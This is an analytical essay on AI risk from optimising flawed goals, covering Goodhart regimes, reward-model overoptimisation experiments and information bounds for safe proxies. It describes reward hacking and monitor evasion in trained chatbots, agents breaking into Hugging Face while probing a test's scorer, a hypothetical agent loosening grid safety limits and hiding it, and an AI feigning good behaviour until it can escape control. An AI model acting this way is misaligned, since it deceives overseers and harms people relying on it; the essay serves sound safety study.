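The blogger Scott Alexander explains that these differences rarely matter in daily life because every moral system grew out of the same everyday cases. Giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad under all of them. The systems lead to very different outcomes when they are followed to extremes. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes his examples, in which utilitarianism fills the universe with rats on heroin and religious morality has everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

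Everyday moral agreement is, in effect, a sampling test. Two people who have agreed on every case they ever discussed know roughly as much about whether they agree about the far future as the researchers know about a proxy that passed on random samples. This could mean that humans really are dangerous to one another at the extremes. But if we think that most people with great power would make a future we could live with, passing such a test may be decent evidence after all.

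Carlsmith leans towards the milder view. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future pleasant. He allows that people's values might converge if they thought about them for long enough, but calls this a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has defended. He argues that anyone who relies on fragility has to explain what protects humans from it and why the same thing couldn't protect us from AI systems.

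The table of weights suggests a possible answer. Suppose you value happiness and beauty equally, but someone who values happiness at 60% and beauty at 40% decides the future. You get 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. If they value happiness at 95%, you get 4.25. Both of you value both things, and how much you lose depends on how far apart your weights are and how steep the trade-offs become. A region of acceptable values therefore makes good sense when people weight the same values differently, but less sense when their values are directly opposed.

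Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) adds two kinds of values that seem less fragile. People who mainly want to prevent something specific, such as suffering, may be satisfied with any future that lacks it. People with "nice" values care at least a little about how things go by other people's standards, so a nice ruler would leave room for wishes the ruler doesn't share. Carlsmith warns that niceness may itself be a narrow target. His conclusion about AI is fairly sober, since he says AI systems differ psychologically from humans much more than humans differ from one another.

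Carlsmith would rather not ask whose values are good enough to run the universe. Human societies work without everyone having the same goals, partly because people share norms and partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Any mind that escaped those limits would be frightening, human or not. But he doesn't think a balance of power is enough. If one AI makes staples, another makes thumbtacks and neither can defeat the other, the world is still a poor one for people, who need some power of their own to have a place in it.

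One reader of the essay objected that, by this reasoning, population growth should worry us, because every new person has slightly different values and dilutes everyone else's influence. Yet few of us think we would be better off with 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion. The reader concluded that adding powerful beings with different values isn't bad in itself, though it could end badly if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. That seems right, and it suggests that the danger depends on how differences in values combine with differences in power, since newborn humans can't overrule everyone who came before them.

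### Judging actions instead of futures

The November 2025 essay is partly a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In Carlsmith's summary, they argue that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training. They think the future such a system would like best is nearly worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent one could take over and bring that future about.

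He sees this as a new form of the older claim that an AI's values have to be exactly right, though Yudkowsky partly separates the two. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the book doesn't rely heavily on fragility because current methods are too crude to produce a near miss. He expects a system to learn parts of the goal fairly well for the situations in its training, but he expects those parts to reach their maximum in outcomes very different from the ones its designers hoped for. This is much more like the spike than the missing sense of boredom.

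Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a system optimising hard enough for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world, but he denies that developers need to build systems with such goals. An AI that people could trust to run the universe without any correction would need extraordinarily accurate values. One that follows instructions and refuses to seize power only has to recognise certain actions as forbidden in the situations it will really face.

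He compares deciding whether a new picture shows a cat with creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers don't recognise cats the way we do, since people can construct pictures that fool a network but wouldn't fool a person. Yet the networks are reliable enough for ordinary use. Creating the most cat-like image depends far more on the network's concept of a cat being accurate, because it means searching for the image that fits that concept best. Nate Soares had set a similar test in response to Grace, saying he would be impressed once the image that a network rates as most face-like looks human.

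In Carlsmith's view, safe behaviour is more like recognising cats. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The two AIs will disagree in some cases, but two people, Bob and Sally, also disagree about honesty in bizarre cases, and we might still trust both of them in an unusual situation that matters. An honest person doesn't search for the most honest action imaginable. They rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons. Even if the most honest and most schmonest actions were very different, neither would have to involve taking over the world.

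Whether this works depends on what the rest of the system does with the options that pass. Suppose an AI has a million options for making money, of which 10,000 would involve seizing power, and its sense of what is forbidden catches all but one in a thousand of those. Ten dangerous options get through, along with 990,000 harmless ones. If the AI picked at random from what was left, the chance of disaster would be about one in 100,000. If seizing power makes more money than anything else, an AI that picks the most profitable option is certain to choose one of the ten. (Systems that deliberately pick at random from good options come later, under "Systems that aim for a range instead of a maximum".)

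Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. AI-safety researchers call it the *nearest unblocked neighbour*, because a system with a strong goal looks for the most effective plan that its rules don't forbid. Giving the rules more weight helps up to a point, but an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says is false. He is more hopeful about giving the AI few dangerous options to begin with, which is easier with systems that are not yet far more capable than people. In the example, removing 9,000 of the 10,000 dangerous options would leave 1,000, of which about one would slip through.

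He argues that the book leaves an important gap. Strange drives imply that an AI will behave oddly in some situations, but not that it will do so in the situations that matter, or that it will try to seize power. He would like to see an argument for the *fragility of corrigibility*, meaning that slightly wrong reasons for accepting correction usually lead to catastrophe. He says any such argument has to be consistent with the fairly good behaviour of late-2025 systems in situations outside their training.

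The theorems by Cross and colleagues, published nine months later, don't supply that argument, because they concern goals about states of the world, which an optimiser pursues to the limit. They are relevant to his comparison with cats, because they show that good behaviour on sampled cases can't rule out a disastrous exception. He would probably agree, since he asks only for enough reliability in the cases that arise, not for proof.

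Some readers of Carlsmith's essay thought he put too much weight on past behaviour. One gave the example of an AI that only wants to maximise its reward. It would behave well while it couldn't escape human control, and nobody should be surprised if it stopped once it could. Carlsmith treats this kind of deliberate deception as a separate and serious danger, and says his argument about strange drives offers no extra protection against it.

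Another reader doubted that training would make rules against seizing power a deep part of an AI's motives. In humans, such rules are tied to how we see ourselves, but the reader thought ordinary training would produce a system that pursues results, with the rules only added on top. Such a system might treat an order to stop as one more obstacle. The reader preferred to make keeping the human in charge the system's main goal, hoping that a system that got this roughly right would want to correct its remaining errors. If that worked, a small error in the goal would shrink over time instead of growing. The first version would still have to be close enough for this to happen, and nobody knows how close that is.

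A third reader pointed out that one developer's restraint doesn't bind anyone else. If somebody will eventually build an AI with ambitious long-term goals, there is a case for building a good one first. Carlsmith answers in a footnote that people could ask safe, obedient AI systems to help deal with that threat. He still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds smarter than ours, and he wants developers to use the earlier, weaker systems to find another way before anyone builds a superintelligent one.

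## How much optimisation a flawed goal can bear

The common summary of the danger from AI, that optimising a wrong goal kills everyone, may mean quite different things to different people because it doesn't specify how wrong the goal is or how strongly the system optimises it. The *limit claim* is that almost every wrong goal has some level of optimisation power at which pursuing it would cause extinction. The *uniform claim* is that at one level of power, pursuing almost any wrong goal would cause extinction. *Quantitative claims* specify how much power makes a goal with a given amount of error deadly.

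The limit claim lets each goal have its own dangerous level. In the three-answer example, every tenfold drop in the hack's starting probability raised that level by about 115, so no single k was dangerous for every version of the proxy, although each version had a dangerous k. If there were only finitely many goals, the limit claim would imply the uniform one, because we could take the highest of their dangerous levels. But that level would come from the goal that tolerates the most optimisation, so we couldn't use it to work out how soon any other goal becomes dangerous.

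A sceptic about AI risk can accept the limit claim and still doubt that anyone is in danger. The dangerous levels of power might be out of reach in practice. Developers might build systems that follow rules or instructions and never push a goal to its extreme. Or people might notice each fault as it appears and correct the goal before anyone uses more power. The claim also covers only "almost every" goal, which allows for exceptions such as a system whose only goal is to switch itself off immediately.

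Their real disagreement is quantitative. A flawed goal can have up to three thresholds: where further optimisation stops helping, where the result becomes worse than no optimisation, and where everyone dies. If these are far apart, people will see things getting worse long before extinction and have time to react. If they nearly coincide, there will be no warning. The theorems and experiments below concern the first two thresholds, so the floor here is the true value people would get with no optimisation. (What a model would need before it could say anything about extinction comes later, under "Decision makers with long horizons or large effects".)

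### Thin and heavy tails

In the simplest statistical model, the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error. Optimising means keeping only the outcomes whose proxy score reaches some minimum, and a higher minimum means stronger optimisation. An outcome can reach the minimum by being good or by having a large error in its favour. Which is more likely depends on the *tails*, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks.

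Suppose true value comes in whole points, with one outcome in ten worth at least 1 point, one in a hundred worth at least 2, and so on. A thin-tailed error might follow the same pattern. For a heavy-tailed error, let the chance that it is at least n points be 1/(n + 1)³.

| Size of error | Chance if thin-tailed | Chance if heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 10% | 12.5% |
| At least 2 points | 1% | 3.7% |
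| At least 10 points | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,331 |
| At least 100 points | 1 in 10^100 | About 1 in a million |

The two errors, one thin-tailed and one heavy-tailed, look much alike in small samples but differ at the extremes. Once an error has reached 100 points, its chance of reaching 101 is 10% if it is thin-tailed and 97% if it is heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

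The next table gives the expected true value of the outcomes that pass.

| Minimum proxy score | Thin-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 25.06 | 0.12 |

When the error is thin-tailed, about half of a high score comes from true value, and selecting harder always helps. When the error is heavy-tailed, a little selection helps, but more undoes the gain. An outcome then has a one in ten billion chance of reaching 10 points through true value alone, but a one in 1,331 chance of doing so through error. Nearly every outcome that reaches 10 points therefore gets there through error, and is no better than one drawn at random.

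Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of true value, expected true value returns to its starting level as the minimum score rises. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit. They call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart", a misleading name in a discussion of extinction, since it means only that optimisation ends up achieving nothing. Selection can't lower expected true value in this model, because a higher true value always makes it easier to reach the minimum score.

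How reassuring that is depends on the starting point. Returning to an ordinary chatbot means some wasted effort, but returning to a powerful system that leaves the world in a random state could be much worse. The next section discusses that case.

### Why a penalty for straying can fail

Developers usually limit optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the proxy has a heavy tail. A system can then raise its proxy score without limit, at almost no penalty, while the true value stays the same.

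For example, suppose a system with the heavy-tailed error above produces errors of at least a million points with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two random answers. Rarer and larger errors could produce the same gain with even less divergence. The Boltzmann rule is undefined here, because at any power above zero the multiplied probabilities add up to infinity.

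Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot answers, and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one model would score very highly. The best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required about 13 units of KL divergence, for an average gain of roughly 0.02. They warn that future proxies may not be thin-tailed. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and capping the reward for a trading system would teach it to ignore huge losses.

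### When large errors go with bad outcomes

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the error is independent of true value, which fails in the cases that worry people most. In an ordinary town, smiling faces are a decent sign of happy people. If a powerful system fills the world with plastic smiling faces and no people are left, the error is enormous because the true value is so low.

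Even a thin-tailed error that averages zero offers little protection if it depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outcomes worth between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The proxy therefore scores the best outcomes accurately, but error never raises their scores, so mediocre outcomes with large positive errors take all the top places. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the selected outcomes tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It should tend to 1, because selection favours the best of the mediocre outcomes, but in either case the gains are limited.

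*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines four regimes.

| Regime | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
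|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and true value goes to its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy stops being informative, but true value still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | True value goes to its minimum |

The thin-tailed example above is benign, and the heavy-tailed one is weak. "Benign" describes only the average. With a minimum score of 50, the selected outcomes average about 25 points of true value. But among those scoring exactly 50, every true value from 0 to 50 is equally likely, so about one in 51 is worth nothing.

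For the strong regime, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value is never negative and averages 1, and that large errors occur mostly where true value is low. They prove that expected true value then falls to zero, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail, which is the opposite of the lesson from the independent case. The table puts numbers into their formulas, with more worrying results. Its columns differ in how quickly the chance of an error above x falls.

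| Minimum proxy score | Expected true value, chance falls as 1/x² | Expected true value, chance falls as 1/x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

With the thinner tail, optimisation first makes things six times better. Then, between scores of 10 and 20, nearly all true value disappears. Someone who had watched only the first half of this would have every reason to continue. (Part of the difference between the columns comes from measuring power by the minimum score. A score of 100 lets through one outcome in 10,000 in the first case and one in 100 million in the second.)

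Majka and El-Mhamdi built this example to make a mathematical point, and nobody has shown that real goals behave like it. But the example does show that early success under a proxy is weak evidence about what happens later.

### Where the measured curves peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the experiment on which most later work builds. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models to predict the gold model's choices on 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the chatbot's gold score.

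They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at the start, and β reflects how quickly its flaws reduce that benefit. Both depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to zero at d = α/β for best-of-n, twice the distance to the peak, and at d = e^(α/β) for reinforcement learning, about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

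On these curves, the first two thresholds are far apart. Suppose quality peaks when the proxy picks the best of 148 answers, which is a KL divergence of 4. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 16, or the best of about 24 million answers. That is far beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested, which stopped at 60,000.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the decline, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A chatbot with five times as many parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty made the chatbot stop earlier along the curve but didn't improve the curve itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits newer methods that train on preferences without a separate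 reward model.

The tail theorems do not easily explain the decline, because gold scores would never fall if errors were thin-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true value, and that answers with large errors tend to have features people dislike. This fits with Gao and colleagues, who attribute the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

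One of the sample questions from Gao and colleagues asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten attempts, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The average over many questions is smoother, but the example illustrates that the gold model is only a proxy too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

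### Measurements from 2026

Later experiments with larger gold models give a more mixed picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies at most 4 billion. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

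where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The curve explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any other answer. Even perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than finding the best of those 2M answers. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K passes roughly ln M, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimisation may start to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

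More data therefore improves safety only slowly. In the most favourable version of the bound, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 13.3, and ten times as many support about 15.6, which raises the largest possible gain by only 8%.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement in proxy score was real. They trained small chatbots for 600 steps against proxies of similar accuracy. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold scores levelled off instead of collapsing, and in the main runs they fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from their peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this stability to the KL penalty, and gold scores fell further in a run with a looser penalty.

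A plateau in the average score can hide serious damage. One chatbot's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 35% to 2% after training against a proxy that rewarded displays of diligence, mostly because it had learned to explain how to look up answers instead of giving them. Chatbots trained against a different proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The ordinary prompts used to calculate the average rarely included questions like these. Someone who only required a minimum average gold score would therefore have missed failures that were disastrous for anyone who needed correct answers.

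In the legal models that *Better Call Reward* studied, accuracy fell almost at once. On 84 held-out questions, it was 50% at step 15 of training, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy score rose. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, hundreds of times smaller than the 4 in the best-of-n illustration. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but accuracy also fell in a second test on 320 questions. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4.

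These results suggest that no single amount of divergence is safe for every proxy. Quality might fall after very little optimisation with one proxy and only after a great deal with another. The results also provide little evidence about extinction, because every system tested was writing text for a score and could do nothing worse than write bad text.

### Can anyone find the turning point in advance?

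*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't tell which regime they are in. That depends on the tail of the proxy's error, which they can't describe because they can't write out everything they want in mathematical form. If they could, they would have used that as the goal. Training adds further errors, because finite data and limited computing power never produce a system that pursues exactly the goal it was given. Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime, where optimising past a turning point makes outcomes worse, a plausible default for general-purpose systems, and want a limit on optimisation before anyone reaches that point.

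The first half of this argument is convincing, because an error could match the thin-tailed one in every test anyone runs and have a heavy tail only beyond that. The two errors in the first table are easier to distinguish. A thousand tests would easily do it, since errors of 2 points or more are nearly four times as common with the heavy tail. The step to the strong regime is weaker. Not knowing the tail is a reason to take that regime seriously, but it doesn't make it likely, and the proofs of it rely on particular kinds of dependence between error and true value.

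Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, or limiting how complex a model can be. But if people know nothing about where the turning point lies, they can't tell whether stopping at half the planned training leaves a wide margin or is already too late, as it would have been for the legal models.

It seems possible to know partly how much optimisation a flawed goal can bear. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Aouad and colleagues offer a limit that depends mainly on how much data the proxy learned from. Both methods assume that stronger optimisation brings nothing new. The first extends a curve, and the second treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal curve, which rules out a hidden disaster. Gao and colleagues warn that their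 curves may fail once systems can manipulate the proxy deliberately.

A limit that doesn't rely on extending a curve comes from replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squares of the changes in probability and so punishes large changes to rare events very heavily. In the example where the system hardly ever produced a million-point error, the KL divergence was 0.0003. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. The average error can't rise by more than

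√(chi-squared divergence) × standard deviation of the error under the original behaviour

For the heavy-tailed error above, that standard deviation is about 0.8, so the average error can rise by at most 0.8 points at a chi-squared divergence of 1.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tightens a bound of this kind for robots that sample many possible movements and favour those a learned reward ranks highest. The weights the planner gives its samples can be used to check whether it is searching too hard, and the theory also gives a threshold for when it shouldn't search at all.

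This partly answers Maier and colleagues, because people need to know only how wrong the proxy is under ordinary behaviour. Even that can be hard to estimate if a one-in-a-million outcome is bad enough to dominate the calculation. Capping the divergence also severely restricts what the system can do. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to about one in a thousand at most, so it could never reliably do anything that was very unlikely to begin with, such as discovering a new drug.

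### Watching true value and stopping

A simpler reply is that developers don't need to know the turning point in advance, because they can check true value as they go and stop when it falls. On the curves from Gao and colleagues, stopping 20% past the peak distance loses only 4% of the gain with best-of-n and about 2% with reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, expected true value has at most one turning point for best-of-n and similar methods. If those conditions hold and expected true value starts to fall after rising, it will not rise again.

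Developers can also use what they learn to build a better proxy and start again. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if each new round of feedback were as useful as the last. On their reinforcement-learning curve, five such rounds would move the peak five times as far out and make it five times as high. They expect this pattern to break down after some number of rounds, but the calculation supports the sceptic's hope that repeated correction could keep pace with growing power.

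The checks have to be frequent and hard to anticipate. Wang and colleagues compared ways of checking answers against the gold score during training and penalising those the proxy had overrated. With the expected penalty held fixed, checking 20% of answers worked better than checking 2% with harsher penalties, and rare, severe checks were barely better than none. When the checks targeted answers above a known threshold, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. This small effect is an early sign that training can teach a system to avoid the monitor as well as exploit the proxy.

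In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The harm was real but far below any catastrophe threshold in law or company policy. This fits the hope that warnings will come before disasters, though one incident can't show that they always will.

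Monitoring works best when quality declines gradually, the damage shows up quickly and people can undo it. All three conditions hold for a chatbot that gets worse, whose developers can go back to last week's version, but none holds for the agent that loosened the safety limits on an electricity grid. Every measured outcome would keep improving until the blackout, so the first clear fall in true value would be the catastrophe. Checking the limits directly would reveal the problem sooner, but only if someone had included them in the measure of true value.

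## When a capable system does worse than one that does nothing

A chatbot that over-optimises a flawed proxy may only waste effort, but a system able to rearrange the world could leave people far worse off. In their March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues, who devised the power-grid agent, ask how much a developer would have to tell such a system about human wishes for it to do no worse than a useless one.

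The theory covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score a system on what it brings about, not how. It leaves out objectives that judge actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a developer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but this also makes it dangerous, because people can't vet methods they haven't thought of.

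### The two baselines

In their model, true value runs from −1 to 1, with the vast majority of outcomes near zero and a few very high or very low.

The *do-nothing baseline* is the best expected true value that a way of behaving can achieve with no information about the world or about what people want. The standard example is an untrained neural network with random weights.

The *random-goal baseline* instead assumes a system that understands its environment completely and pursues its goal perfectly, but whose goal contains no information about the world or human wishes. The baseline is the best expected true value that any such goal can achieve.

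Marklund and colleagues imagine two versions of a humanoid robot that sees through cameras and moves by controlling its joints. In the first, an untrained network controls the robot, which falls over and lies there because anything more, good or bad, would take skills it doesn't have. In the second, the robot is superintelligent and the untrained network supplies its goal by scoring camera images. Some images score higher than others for no particular reason, and the robot does everything it can to see those, which may mean changing the world until it looks nothing like ours.

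Neither robot has any information about what people want. The first is harmless because it is also incompetent.

A malicious system could do even worse, since it would search for whatever people hate most. A system with an arbitrary goal has no reason to look for those outcomes, so the random-goal baseline is near zero rather than at the bottom of the scale.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when its expected true value falls below a *safety threshold*. This threshold can lie anywhere from slightly above the random-goal baseline up to the do-nothing baseline. If it is set at the do-nothing baseline, any net harm counts as a catastrophe. Unlike the legal limits on deaths and damage, the threshold depends on how much people already have to lose.

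If a superintelligent coding agent did nothing, the power grid would keep the value it has today under its human staff, which is the do-nothing baseline. Random actions by the agent would cause a few minor problems at most, because getting even one software change accepted takes considerable skill. Loosening the safety limits and altering the simulator to hide the change would take far more skill.

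A patch to the score could prevent that trick, and Marklund and colleagues accept that no particular disaster is inevitable. They worry that there are too many possible tricks for anyone to list and exclude in advance, and their first theorem is an attempt to measure how many there are.

### How much the proxy has to contain

*Theorem 1* concerns a system that knows exactly how its actions lead to outcomes and always chooses the action with the highest expected proxy score. If its expected true value reaches the safety threshold, then

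I ≥ D ÷ A

where

D = T × log₂(T/R) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − R))

- I is the information that the proxy carries about true value, in bits.
- T is the safety threshold.
- R is the random-goal baseline plus half the standard deviation of true value under a random goal. The extra half allows for outcomes with negative value.
- A is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed system could bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designers consider possible.

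The information I sets a minimum on how much the designers have to communicate. A million-bit message can convey at most a million bits about human wishes, and one person's choice between two answers can convey at most one bit.

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability R. It measures how much better than chance the system has to do. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is good, the rest are worthless, and nothing distinguishes the good ones. Picking a good outcome every time takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and picking a good outcome half the time takes at least 2.3 bits.

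Knowing one good outcome is little use if the system can't bring it about, and dividing by A accounts for this. The designers fix the proxy before anyone knows what will be possible, so they need a second choice in case the first is out of reach, a third in case the second is, and so on. Marklund and colleagues call this list a contingency plan. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a system working down the list will go through a million entries on average to find one it can bring about. Nobody knows in advance which entry that will be, so the designers have to get the whole list roughly right.

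In a simplified proof, the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, exactly one of which will turn out to be attainable. Whichever group it is, the system picks the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. To reach the threshold on average, the proxy needs about D bits of information about each group. Because the groups are unrelated, information about one doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs about a million times D bits in total.

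### Is the amount prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, so the table below uses illustrative ones. It sets the safety threshold at 0.5 and gives the least information the proxy could contain.

| Random-goal term R | Divergence D | Attainability of one in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 740 bits | 740,000 bits | 740 million bits |
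| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 2,300 bits | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 bits | 9,000 bits | 9.0 million bits | 9.0 billion bits |

The requirement depends much more on how attainable outcomes are than on how bad a random goal would be. Cutting R ten-thousandfold, from 0.01 to 0.000001, increases the requirement less than fourfold, while making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain increases it a thousandfold.

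In the middle row, an attainability of one in a million requires about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel. One in a billion requires about 290 megabytes, or nearly fifty million words.

At one bit per comparison, collecting 2.3 million bits would take 23 times as many comparisons as the 100,000 that Gao and colleagues used. Collecting 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, would take a thousand people about 19 years of ordinary working days if each made one comparison a minute. But developers already train language models on terabytes of text, much of it about what people want and complain about. Nobody has measured how much of that text is information about true value in the theorem's sense, but 290 megabytes seems possible.

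Having enough information wouldn't make the proxy safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum. The railway proxy that Cross and colleagues describe is right about three of the four states and still crashes the trains. (Marklund and colleagues' 2025 example of a slight error that does severe damage comes later, under "Decision makers with long horizons or large effects".)

Marklund and colleagues think the information required is far more than 290 megabytes. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent, meaning the full record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, and so might take millions or billions of terabytes.

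The formula supports this figure only with a further assumption. D is closer to the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. It isn't the number needed to write out an outcome in full. For D to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, R would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion, and that divisor has nearly five trillion digits.

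Almost every possible terabyte of log data is meaningless noise, so records of a working power grid are a tiny share of the total. But a very short rule, such as "no noise", would exclude nearly all the bad outcomes. Theorem 1 assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, which rules out such shortcuts. Millions of terabytes are therefore needed only if almost every outcome is bad, which is plausible for raw data, and no short description captures what makes those outcomes bad, which isn't plausible.

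### When one outcome is a guide to another

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is a limitation, and they relax the assumption in *Theorem 2*. They divide the outcomes into *cells*. All the outcomes in a cell have the same true value, so learning that one is good shows that they all are. The values of different cells are independent. The formula is the same as before, except that A is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

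They argue that this hardly helps the designers. In their coding example, they assume that each action leads to one definite outcome and that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then as hard to reach as any single outcome in it, so a factor in the millions stays in the millions.

The conclusion depends on that last supposition. Take a cell of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the chance that at least one is attainable is one in a million, and the proxy still needs 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, that chance is 63%, and the proxy needs only 3.7 bits.

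A power grid may often be closer to the second case. An engineer couldn't reproduce the exact log of one quiet day, but could easily bring about a day when the power stayed on and nobody touched the safety limits. The bound is weak if even one cell is highly attainable.

One could reply that such a cell isn't uniformly good, because an agent could keep the power on and the limits unchanged while doing something terrible that the description doesn't mention. The designers would have to split the cell to exclude this behaviour, then split it again for the next one they found. Theorem 2 was meant to establish how finely they would have to split the cells, but it takes the cells as given. It therefore shows how the information requirement depends on the way human values group outcomes, but not that the requirement is large.

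Both theorems also assume that an outcome's true value is unrelated to whether it is attainable. Under this assumption, ordinary behaviour can still lead to a good outcome, but attainable outcomes can't be better on the whole than unattainable ones. A second paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives several reasons to expect a connection. People have shaped the world to suit themselves and keep improving it. They also evolved to suit the world, which is why they want the oxygen their planet has, though nobody chose the level.

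If so, the world around a system already contains much information about human wishes, and designers wouldn't have to supply all of it. But an extremely capable system could still move beyond those familiar conditions, and the assumption is more reasonable there.

### Is ignorance really harmless?

The contrast between the two robots depends on random behaviour doing little damage. In the second paper, Marklund and colleagues accept that in some environments, random actions could change the world radically for the worse. A system that already controls the valves of a chemical plant, for instance, might do nearly as much damage by acting at random as by pursuing a random goal.

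They therefore replace the do-nothing baseline with the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. The difference matters whenever a system takes over a job that somebody has to do. For example, a plane may crash if its autopilot is engaged but does nothing, whereas pilots would be flying the plane if it had no autopilot.

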